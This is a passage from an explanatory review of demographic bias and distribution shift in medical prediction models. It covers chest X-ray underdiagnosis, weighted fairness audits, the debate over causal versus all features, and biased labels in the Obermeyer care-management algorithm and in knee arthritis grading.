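*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* later tested a larger, general-purpose X-ray model on five international datasets. The model consistently underdiagnosed women, younger patients and Black patients, and its gaps between groups were larger than those of board-certified radiologists. Because the gaps persisted across sites, a quirk of one hospital can't explain them, but a bias common to many hospitals' records might.

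X-ray collections differ in their labels as well as their patients. *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts* moved models between two large American collections and noted that separate teams had defined and assigned the labels. When the performance gap between groups grows after such a move, the model may be performing worse for one group, or the new labels may follow different rules for that group.

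### Unequal performance from a correct model

Even with perfect labels, a performance gap between groups may not be due to a flaw in the model. Pfohl and colleagues therefore propose a better comparison in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*. They assume that fairness in the case at hand means predicting accurately for every group.

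Suppose there are two kinds of patients. In every group, clear cases have a 10% risk of disease and doubtful cases have a 60% risk. A perfect model predicts these risks exactly and classifies clear cases as healthy and doubtful cases as ill, so it is right for 90% of clear cases and 60% of doubtful ones.

| | Clear cases | Doubtful cases | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | 80% | 20% | 84% |
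| Group 1 | 40% | 60% | 72% |

The 12-point gap is about as large as the one in Colombia, although the model is perfect.

**Weighted evaluation** removes the part of a gap caused by such differences. To match group 0's mix, the auditor counts each of group 1's clear cases twice and each doubtful case as one third of a case. Group 1's weighted accuracy is then also 84%, so the gap disappears. If only 30% of group 1's doubtful cases were ill, the model would be wrong about most of them, and its weighted accuracy for group 1 would be 78%. The remaining 6-point gap would be evidence of a real fault.

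The auditor has to decide what to match the groups on, and the causal diagram determines which choices work:

| Difference between the groups | Model | Match the groups on |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs cause the outcome, and only the mix of inputs differs | Best possible, with or without the group as an input | The inputs or the score |
| The outcome causes the inputs, and only its prevalence differs | Any model that doesn't use the group | The outcome |
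| Any other difference | Best possible, with the group as an input | The score |

In these cases, matching makes every average measure of performance equal. Matching therefore tests conditional independence, because a gap that remains afterward shows that the scores and outcomes still depend on the group. Ordinary comparisons are still useful because they show which groups receive worse predictions, whatever the reason.

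Schrouff's team made a rough comparison of this kind by looking at one skin condition at a time. In a further test on data from skin cancer clinics in Australia and New Zealand, the model's accuracy on one benign growth differed by 32 points between age groups, compared with 4 in the US data. The model recognised this growth better in older patients there, although its overall accuracy was lower for them. Differences in how common each condition was can't explain a gap within a single condition.

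The method can't detect biased labels, though. Matching on the score would reveal no problem with the clinic's model, for the same reason that the model passes a calibration check on the archive. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

### Causal features against all features

The medical studies show that fairness and accuracy can fail to transfer, but they don't show whether causal knowledge would have helped. A popular idea is that a model should use only the causes of an outcome, because their relationship to the outcome is the most likely to be the same everywhere. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) tested this idea on 16 prediction tasks that use tables of data about people, such as predicting income, unemployment or hospital readmission.

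For each task, they used existing research to sort the available features. In the diabetes task, they classed education and past smoking as causal. They classed obesity as only "arguably causal", because insulin treatment can also make people gain weight, and high blood pressure as "anti-causal", meaning that diabetes causes it. They then trained many kinds of model on each set of features in some domains and tested them in another, such as a different population.

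Models with all the features had the best accuracy in both the old and new domains in all 16 tasks, up to statistical error. In seven tasks, the causal features alone were so uninformative that the best model using them predicted the most common outcome for everyone. In all five tasks with features that were effects of the outcome, adding those features to the causal ones improved accuracy in the new domain. Training methods designed to find stable relationships did no better than ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features.

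Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, repeated the comparison on eight datasets. For XGBoost, a widely used method based on decision trees, average accuracy was as follows:

| Features | Training domain | New domain |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 81.2% | 69.9% |
| Arguably causal | 84.8% | 76.7% |
| All | 85.2% | 77.0% |

Nearly all of the gain came from adding the arguably causal features. A neural network did slightly better in the new domain with those features than with the full set, at 73.8% against 73.3%. Using every feature is therefore a good default, but not always the best choice.

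To check for mistakes in how they had sorted the features, Nastl and Hardt moved single features between sets and tried 500 random subsets per task. Almost nothing beat the full set of features. The exception was predicting whether a student would answer a question correctly, where leaving out the skill that the question tested improved accuracy in the new domain. This doesn't support the popular idea that causal features transfer better either, since the skill is almost certainly a cause of the student's answer.

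#### What this means for the theory

The theorem behind the causes-only rule concerns the worst case. If the data include every cause of the outcome, and the outcome's mechanism stays fixed, then no predictor has a lower maximum error than the causes-only model when the features can change by any amount. Another model can still do better in a particular new place. Nastl and Hardt say that their findings don't contradict the theory, but that its assumptions are unlikely to hold in data like theirs.

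Transportability theory doesn't recommend using only causes, as the example with the ten causes showed. No one drew selection diagrams for the 16 tasks, so the study tested a rule of thumb and not the theory. But the result still counts against the theory's usefulness. If experts can't supply a credible diagram for income or diabetes, a proof about what follows from the diagram won't help much. Algorithms for finding causes from data rarely found any in these tasks. Nastl and Hardt conclude that the burden of proof is on those who promote causal methods, which seems right for data of this kind.

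They offer a partial explanation for the success of using everything. If each domain is a reweighting of the others, they argue, the best classifier in one is the best in all. This is true when the weights depend only on the features, as under covariate shift, but not in general. A change in prevalence reweights people by their outcome, and this can change which classifier is best.

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, reply that on the three tasks where supposedly causal features had done worst, many of them were among the features whose relation to the outcome changed most between domains. Race and place of birth, used to predict income, are examples. For many other features, the relation barely changed. Machlanski and colleagues infer that the causal labels were wrong or that there were hidden confounders. But an unrecorded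 cause that differs between domains could produce the same changes without being a confounder, so the instability doesn't show that the labels were wrong.

They add a simulation in which one feature keeps its relation to the outcome while the other features' relations reverse. The model that uses only the stable feature performs best. They call the other features non-causal, but their equation computes the outcome from those features too. The simulation therefore shows the danger of relying on a relation that changes, whether or not it is causal.

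Reddy and colleagues blame hidden confounding for the original result. A state's economic policy, for example, may affect both household income and who receives food stamps. If the policy isn't in the data, the relation between income and food stamps changes from state to state, and extra features help by acting as proxies for it. Their simulations show that this can happen, but their evidence that it happened in the real datasets is weaker. They estimate the dependence between outcome and domain, given the features, at about 2 in seven of the eight datasets, but this quantity can't exceed 1 bit for a yes-or-no outcome, so the estimates must be wrong.

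The choice of benchmark may matter more than either explanation. Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo (2024) argue in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* that a dataset can reveal an advantage of causal methods only if associations that help in training reverse or become much weaker in the test domain. Where that happens, accuracy in training no longer strongly predicts accuracy elsewhere. Yang's X-ray models probably didn't face such a shift, since their ranking changed little from one collection to the next.

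All of these tests also measure how well a model predicts the recorded outcome. In the diabetes task, the model predicts whether a person has a diagnosis, and one of its features is health insurance. If uninsured people are less likely to see a doctor, insurance will help to predict a *diagnosis* in every domain, and a model that uses it will score better in each. But the same model would underestimate how many uninsured people have *diabetes*, so a feature that helps a model move between real populations can make it worse in the unbiased one.

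### How large a shift has to be

Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, give an example that shows when each side of this debate is right. The outcome $Y$ is the sum of two causes and noise. $Y$ has two effects, each equal to $Y$ plus its own noise, and every noise term has variance 1. In the target population, both causes and one effect shift up by $t$, while the other effect keeps its old relation to $Y$.

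| Inputs | Mean squared error in the target | No shift | $t=1$ | $t=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | $1/3 + t^2/9$ | 0.33 | 0.44 | 1.33 |
| The causes and the stable effect | $1/2$ | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The causes only | $1$ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The model with every input gives the unstable effect a weight of one third, so a shift of $t$ moves the prediction by $t/3$. That adds less error than leaving the effect out until $t$ reaches about 1.2. For larger shifts, the model that leaves out only the unstable effect is best. The model that uses only the causes is never best here, and it beats the model with every input only when $t$ exceeds about 2.4.

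A developer who doesn't know $t$ can use a few labelled cases from the target to choose between the models. Kostin and colleagues prove that, for linear models, the number needed is roughly proportional to $1/\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the difference between the two models' errors. No method can reliably choose with far fewer. A large shift therefore makes the choice easy. When the errors are close, the choice takes more cases, but picking the worse model adds little error. In their simulation, eight labelled cases were enough to come fairly close to the better model at moderate shifts, but four often weren't.

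The labels have to be right. For the clinic, $\Delta$ is the squared difference between a score of 0.45 and the true risk of 0.60, or 0.0225, so the rule suggests some multiple of 44 patients. An ordinary power calculation shows that telling a 45% risk from a 60% risk takes about 70 group 1 patients with the shadow, each with a verified diagnosis.

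## Cases where biased labels were checked against a better measure

Verified diagnoses are rare, but researchers sometimes have a second measurement of the condition a training label was supposed to record. Comparing the two can reveal part of what the label missed. The best-known comparison involves an algorithm that US health systems used to help decide which patients should get extra care.

### Health costs in place of illness

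Care-management programmes give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use commercial algorithms to choose the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used of these algorithms. The study used the algorithm's inputs and scores, along with later costs and health records, for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

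The algorithm used one year's insurance claims, without the patient's race, to predict the next year's medical spending. Here spending is the label $Y$ and illness is the true condition $Z$. The arrow $Z \to Y$ exists because ill people need more care, and the pathway $A \to Y$ exists because Black patients received less care for the same illness. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty, distrust of the health system and doctors' prejudices all contribute. This is an annotation disparity even though every recorded cost may be correct. The same factors affect the claims used as inputs, so the data also contain a presentation disparity.

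The model's scores were fairly well calibrated to cost for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost \$5,147 and White patients \$4,995. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26% more than the White patients' average of 3.8. Among patients with the same number of conditions, Black patients cost \$1,801 less per year, so an accurate prediction of cost had to underestimate how ill they were.

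Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. In the simulation, the Black share of patients who qualified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

No retrained model should be expected to reach 46.5%, because the swaps relied on patients' actual health in the year being predicted. A more realistic figure comes from three new models, which Obermeyer and colleagues trained in the same way on different labels:

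| Label | Black share of the top 3% of scores | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients without any fairness constraint. The model trained on chronic conditions identified ill patients better but expensive patients less well.

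Doctors made the final decision for most patients, but their decisions did little to correct the problem. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random among those with similar scores. That difference could easily be due to chance. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level would have raised the figure to 26.9%.

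The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then kept the model's inputs and training process but replaced the cost label with an index that combined cost and health. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. This is strong evidence for changing the label because it comes from a national dataset and the company's own system. The test covered only the model's scores, so it doesn't show whether patients became healthier.

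#### Whether the count of illnesses is unbiased

The count of chronic conditions comes from diagnoses in medical records, so it leaves out undiagnosed illnesses. If poor access to care lowers spending, it probably lowers the number of diagnoses too.

If doctors had recorded 90% of White patients' conditions and 80% of Black patients', the recorded averages of 3.8 and 4.8 would correspond to true averages of 4.2 and 6.0, and the gap would be 42% instead of 26%. A model that predicted recorded conditions perfectly would still underestimate Black patients' illness. A Black patient and a White patient with the same score would have the same expected number of recorded conditions, but the Black patient would be expected to have 12.5% more actual conditions.

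Obermeyer and colleagues therefore also compared measurements that don't depend on a diagnosis. At equal scores, Black patients had blood pressure that was 5.7 mmHg higher, more severe diabetes, and worse results for kidney function, cholesterol and anaemia. A blood test can still miss people, because somebody has to order it. But the results would be unlikely to all be worse for Black patients if the gap in diagnoses came only from record-keeping.

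Even a perfect measure of illness might not identify the patients the programme would help most. The health system assumes that the sickest patients benefit most. If the programme can't help some very ill patients, the right label would be the causal effect of enrolling, which no single patient's record contains.

### Estimating illness where only costs exist

Many health systems have cost data but no good measure of health. *BaBE* (Binkyte, Gorla and Palamidessi, 2024) uses this as one of its motivating examples for a method that estimates the missing variable. The method requires a source population in which the true condition $Z$ has been measured. From that population, it estimates how the recorded variable $Y$ depends on the condition and the group $A$, $P(y \mid z, a)$. It assumes that this relation holds in the target population, where only $Y$ and $A$ are available.

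The method begins by guessing how common each value of $Z$ is in each group, and improves the guess with expectation-maximisation, the procedure mentioned earlier for estimating a new prevalence:

$$\hat P_{\text{new}}(z \mid a) = \sum_y P^*(y \mid a)\,\frac{P(y \mid z, a)\,\hat P_{\text{old}}(z \mid a)}{\sum_{z'} P(y \mid z', a)\,\hat P_{\text{old}}(z' \mid a)}$$

By Bayes' rule, the fraction is the probability of condition $z$ for someone with record $y$, if the old guess is right. Averaging it over the target's records gives the new guess.

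Suppose doctors miss a quarter of group 1's cases and never record a healthy person as ill, and a new clinic's records list 30% of group 1 as ill. The first guess is that half of the group is ill. Under that guess, someone recorded as healthy has a 20% chance of being ill, so the next guess is 30% plus 20% of the remaining 70%, or 44%. The next two rounds give 41.5% and 40.5%, approaching the correct figure of 40%.

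The final step uses Bayes' rule again to estimate each person's condition from their record and group. It doesn't help in this example, because everyone recorded as healthy has the same 14% chance of being ill, and "healthy" is still the most likely answer for each of them. The method is more useful when the record has many possible values. If \$6,000 of spending usually indicates three chronic conditions in a White patient and four in a Black patient, the method can assign them different levels of need.

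This method allows the groups to differ in how ill they really are, unlike methods that enforce demographic parity. In tests on artificial data, Binkyte and colleagues compared it with a decision tree trained on the source population's true conditions. The two were about equally accurate when the groups' conditions had the same distribution as in the source. When one group's average condition changed, the tree became less accurate because it had learned the source's $P(z \mid y, a)$, which depends on how common each condition is.

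Their test on real data was less informative. They used 8,243 people from a US health survey, with biological age, estimated from biomarkers, as the true condition and age in years as the biased record of it. The method was almost equally likely to recognise a biological age of 75 or more in Black and White people, and it was more accurate overall than two methods that aim for demographic parity. But age in years drives biological age, so the relation between them, which the method treats as a fixed mechanism, would change in a population with a different mix of ages. All the data came from one survey, so the test couldn't show whether that relation holds in another population.

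The assumption is a strong one for health costs. The \$1,801 gap comes from insured patients at one hospital. In a region where many people are uninsured, the same illness could lead to very different spending. The selection diagram would then need a node pointing to $Y$, and the source's $P(y \mid z, a)$ would no longer apply.

### Knee pain that radiologists' grades don't explain

Labels can be biased even when they weren't chosen for convenience. Radiologists grade knee arthritis from 0 to 4 on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which doctors developed decades ago in White British populations. Black patients in the United States report much more knee pain than White patients with the same grade. The extra pain may come from outside the knee, for example from stress, or it may come from damage that an X-ray can show but the scale doesn't capture.

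Researchers tested the second explanation with X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a US study of people who had arthritis of the knee or were at high risk of it. They trained a neural network to predict how much pain patients reported in each knee, and tested it on 1,295 patients whose images it had not seen. The pain scale ran from 0 to 100, and Black patients' scores were on average 10.6 points worse than other patients'. The researchers then measured how much of this gap remained between patients with the same severity score:

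| Gap between | Points | Share explained by radiologists' grades | Share explained by the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and other patients | 10.6 | 9% | 43% |
| Lower and higher incomes | 4.2 | 16% | 32% |
| People without and with a college degree | 5.3 | 8% | 30% |

If $D$ is the damage inside the knee, the arrows $D \to X$ and $D \to Y$ exist whether the label $Y$ is the grade or the pain. The grading scale may omit some kinds of damage that are more common in Black patients, and a model trained on grades would then miss them too. The researchers trained a network on the grades to check their methods, and its predictions accounted for 87% of the variation in the grades.

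The choice of label could affect who gets surgery. The researchers counted a knee as potentially eligible if the patient had severe pain and the knee looked severely damaged. If the total number of knees classed as severe stayed the same, using the network's scores instead of the grades would raise the eligible share of Black patients' knees from 11% to 22%. The study had no data on whether surgery would help these patients, so it doesn't show that they should have it.

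#### Whether reported pain is unbiased

Reported pain doesn't depend on a radiologist's judgement, but race can affect it in ways other than through physical damage. Stress, isolation and poor treatment can make the same damage hurt more. A model that sees only an X-ray can't observe these things, but if the image revealed the patient's race, the model could use race as a proxy for them. Since Black patients report more pain, ordinary training would teach the model to predict more pain for them. A model that learned only this would seem to explain the whole racial gap in pain without detecting any damage.

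The network predicted pain better than the grades did within every racial, income and education group the researchers examined, so it can't have been using group membership alone. Group membership could still explain part of the 43%.

One network was trained without any Black patients, so it couldn't have learned that Black patients report more pain. It still explained about a fifth of the racial gap, 2.3 times as much as the grades did. Networks trained on equally large but diverse samples explained 4.9 times as much as the grades. The researchers credit the diversity of the training data, which would allow a network to learn about damage that is rare in White patients, but some of the improvement could also come from the networks recognising race. The fifth explained by the network trained without Black patients is therefore the firmest evidence that the grades miss something inside the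 knee, and the rest of the 43% is harder to interpret.

MRI scans were available for 22% of the observations. On these, standard MRI scores explained only 2% of the racial gap, while the network, using X-rays, explained 52%. The comparison reduced each MRI scan to ten yes-or-no findings, which may have discarded the important details. This could explain the odd result that X-rays seemed to reveal so much relevant damage that MRI scans missed.

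The network explained only 16% of the variation in pain between knees, compared with 10% for the grades, so it is better suited to studying differences between groups than to judging how much pain an individual patient should feel.

### The dispute over chest X-rays

For the chest X-ray models discussed at the start, nobody had a better measure for the full datasets. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues trained models on three large collections, and on all three combined, to predict the label "no finding". They defined the underdiagnosis rate as the share of patients with a recorded disease whom the model classified as healthy. In the Boston collection, this rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients with Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. It was often higher still for people who belonged to two of these groups. In another collection,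 the rate was instead higher for men and for people over 80, but the test set included very few people over 80.

The groups with more missed disease generally had fewer false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argued that random errors would increase both, so the models must be selectively calling these groups healthy. They acknowledged that their labels came from clinical records and might contain the same bias.

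Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker objected in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis by machine learning* (2022) that such a study can't identify the cause. The groups differed in age and in how often they were healthy. In one collection, 7% of White women over 40 and 9% of Black women over 40 had the label "no finding". Among women under 40, the figures were 15% for White women and 21% for Black women. Differences like these are enough to produce unequal error rates when a model applies one cut-off to everybody.

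Suppose every label is correct, and half of younger patients but only a quarter of older ones are healthy. Scans look clean for 70% of healthy people and 5% of ill people, and ambiguous for 30% of healthy people and 20% of ill people. The other ill people have obvious signs of disease. An ambiguous scan then means a 60% chance of being healthy for a younger patient and a 33% chance for an older one. An ideal model that can recognise age calls the younger patient healthy and the older one ill:

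| | Ill people called healthy | Healthy people called ill |
|---|---|---|
| Younger patients | 25% | 0% |
| Older patients | 5% | 30% |

The example shows the same pattern that Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found, but without any biased labels. Differences in age and in the type and size of abnormalities contribute to the racial gaps in three large X-ray collections. The younger patients in the example still have their illnesses missed five times as often, so the pattern can matter clinically whatever its cause.

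The remedy also depends on the cause. Separate cut-offs for each group can correct for differences in prevalence but, as Bernhardt and colleagues stress, not for biased labels. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had already argued against separate cut-offs, because they are hard to estimate for small groups and because equalising both kinds of error can mean deliberately making predictions worse for one group.

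#### What a biased test set can hide

The test labels would share any bias in the training labels, so Bernhardt and colleagues warned that a model that learned the doctors' bias might show no gap between groups, while a fair model might show one. They were right that this can happen, but whether it does depends on which cases the doctors missed and which error the auditor measures.

If doctors recorded 75 of 100 ill people in group 1 as ill and missed exactly the 25 faintest cases, a model could learn to call faint cases in that group healthy. It would find all 75 recorded cases, so the test would not reveal its mistakes. If the doctors instead missed a quarter of all cases at random, and 40 of the 100 ill people had the faint shadow from the clinic example, a model trained in the ordinary way would learn to call everyone in the group with the shadow healthy. The shadow would appear in 30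 of the 75 recorded cases, so the test would correctly show that the model misses 40% of cases.

| Model tested on group 1 | Ill people it really misses | Ill people it appears to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from doctors who missed the faintest cases | 25% | 0% |
| Learned from doctors who missed cases at random | 40% | 40% |
| Finds every ill person | 0% | 0% |

The last model is the fair one, and the test would penalise it. Its 25 extra correct diagnoses would count as false alarms, so the model would appear to call too many people in group 1 ill. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found fewer false alarms in most under-served groups, so this mechanism can't explain their results. Either differences in prevalence or a model that learned from missed diagnoses can explain them, and the published error rates don't distinguish between the two.

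Another weakness of the labels was that software had extracted them from radiologists' written reports. In one of the collections, the software's "no finding" labels agreed only moderately with radiologists' own annotations (an F1 score of 0.76). Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues warned that nobody had checked whether such software works equally well for every group of patients. The diagram therefore needs one path from group to label through the doctor and another through the software.

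Mukherjee, Shen and Liu (2022) published a second comment, *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*, and Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues replied to both comments in *Nature Medicine* the same year. Later research has continued to use the disputed measure. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* found the same inverse relation between missed disease and false alarms in a newer model, across several datasets. The relation is therefore unlikely to be a fluke of one dataset, but differences in prevalence could still explain it, since they would also recur across datasets.

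Bernhardt and colleagues present the problem as a dilemma. If the test labels are right, the training labels are right too, and the model had no biased labels to learn from. Relabeling a sample of the test set would avoid this dilemma, much as retesting would for the clinic. Radiologists who didn't know the patients' groups could reread the scans, but they would still miss any disease that doesn't show on an X-ray. Ideally, the sample would therefore include diagnoses confirmed by later tests.
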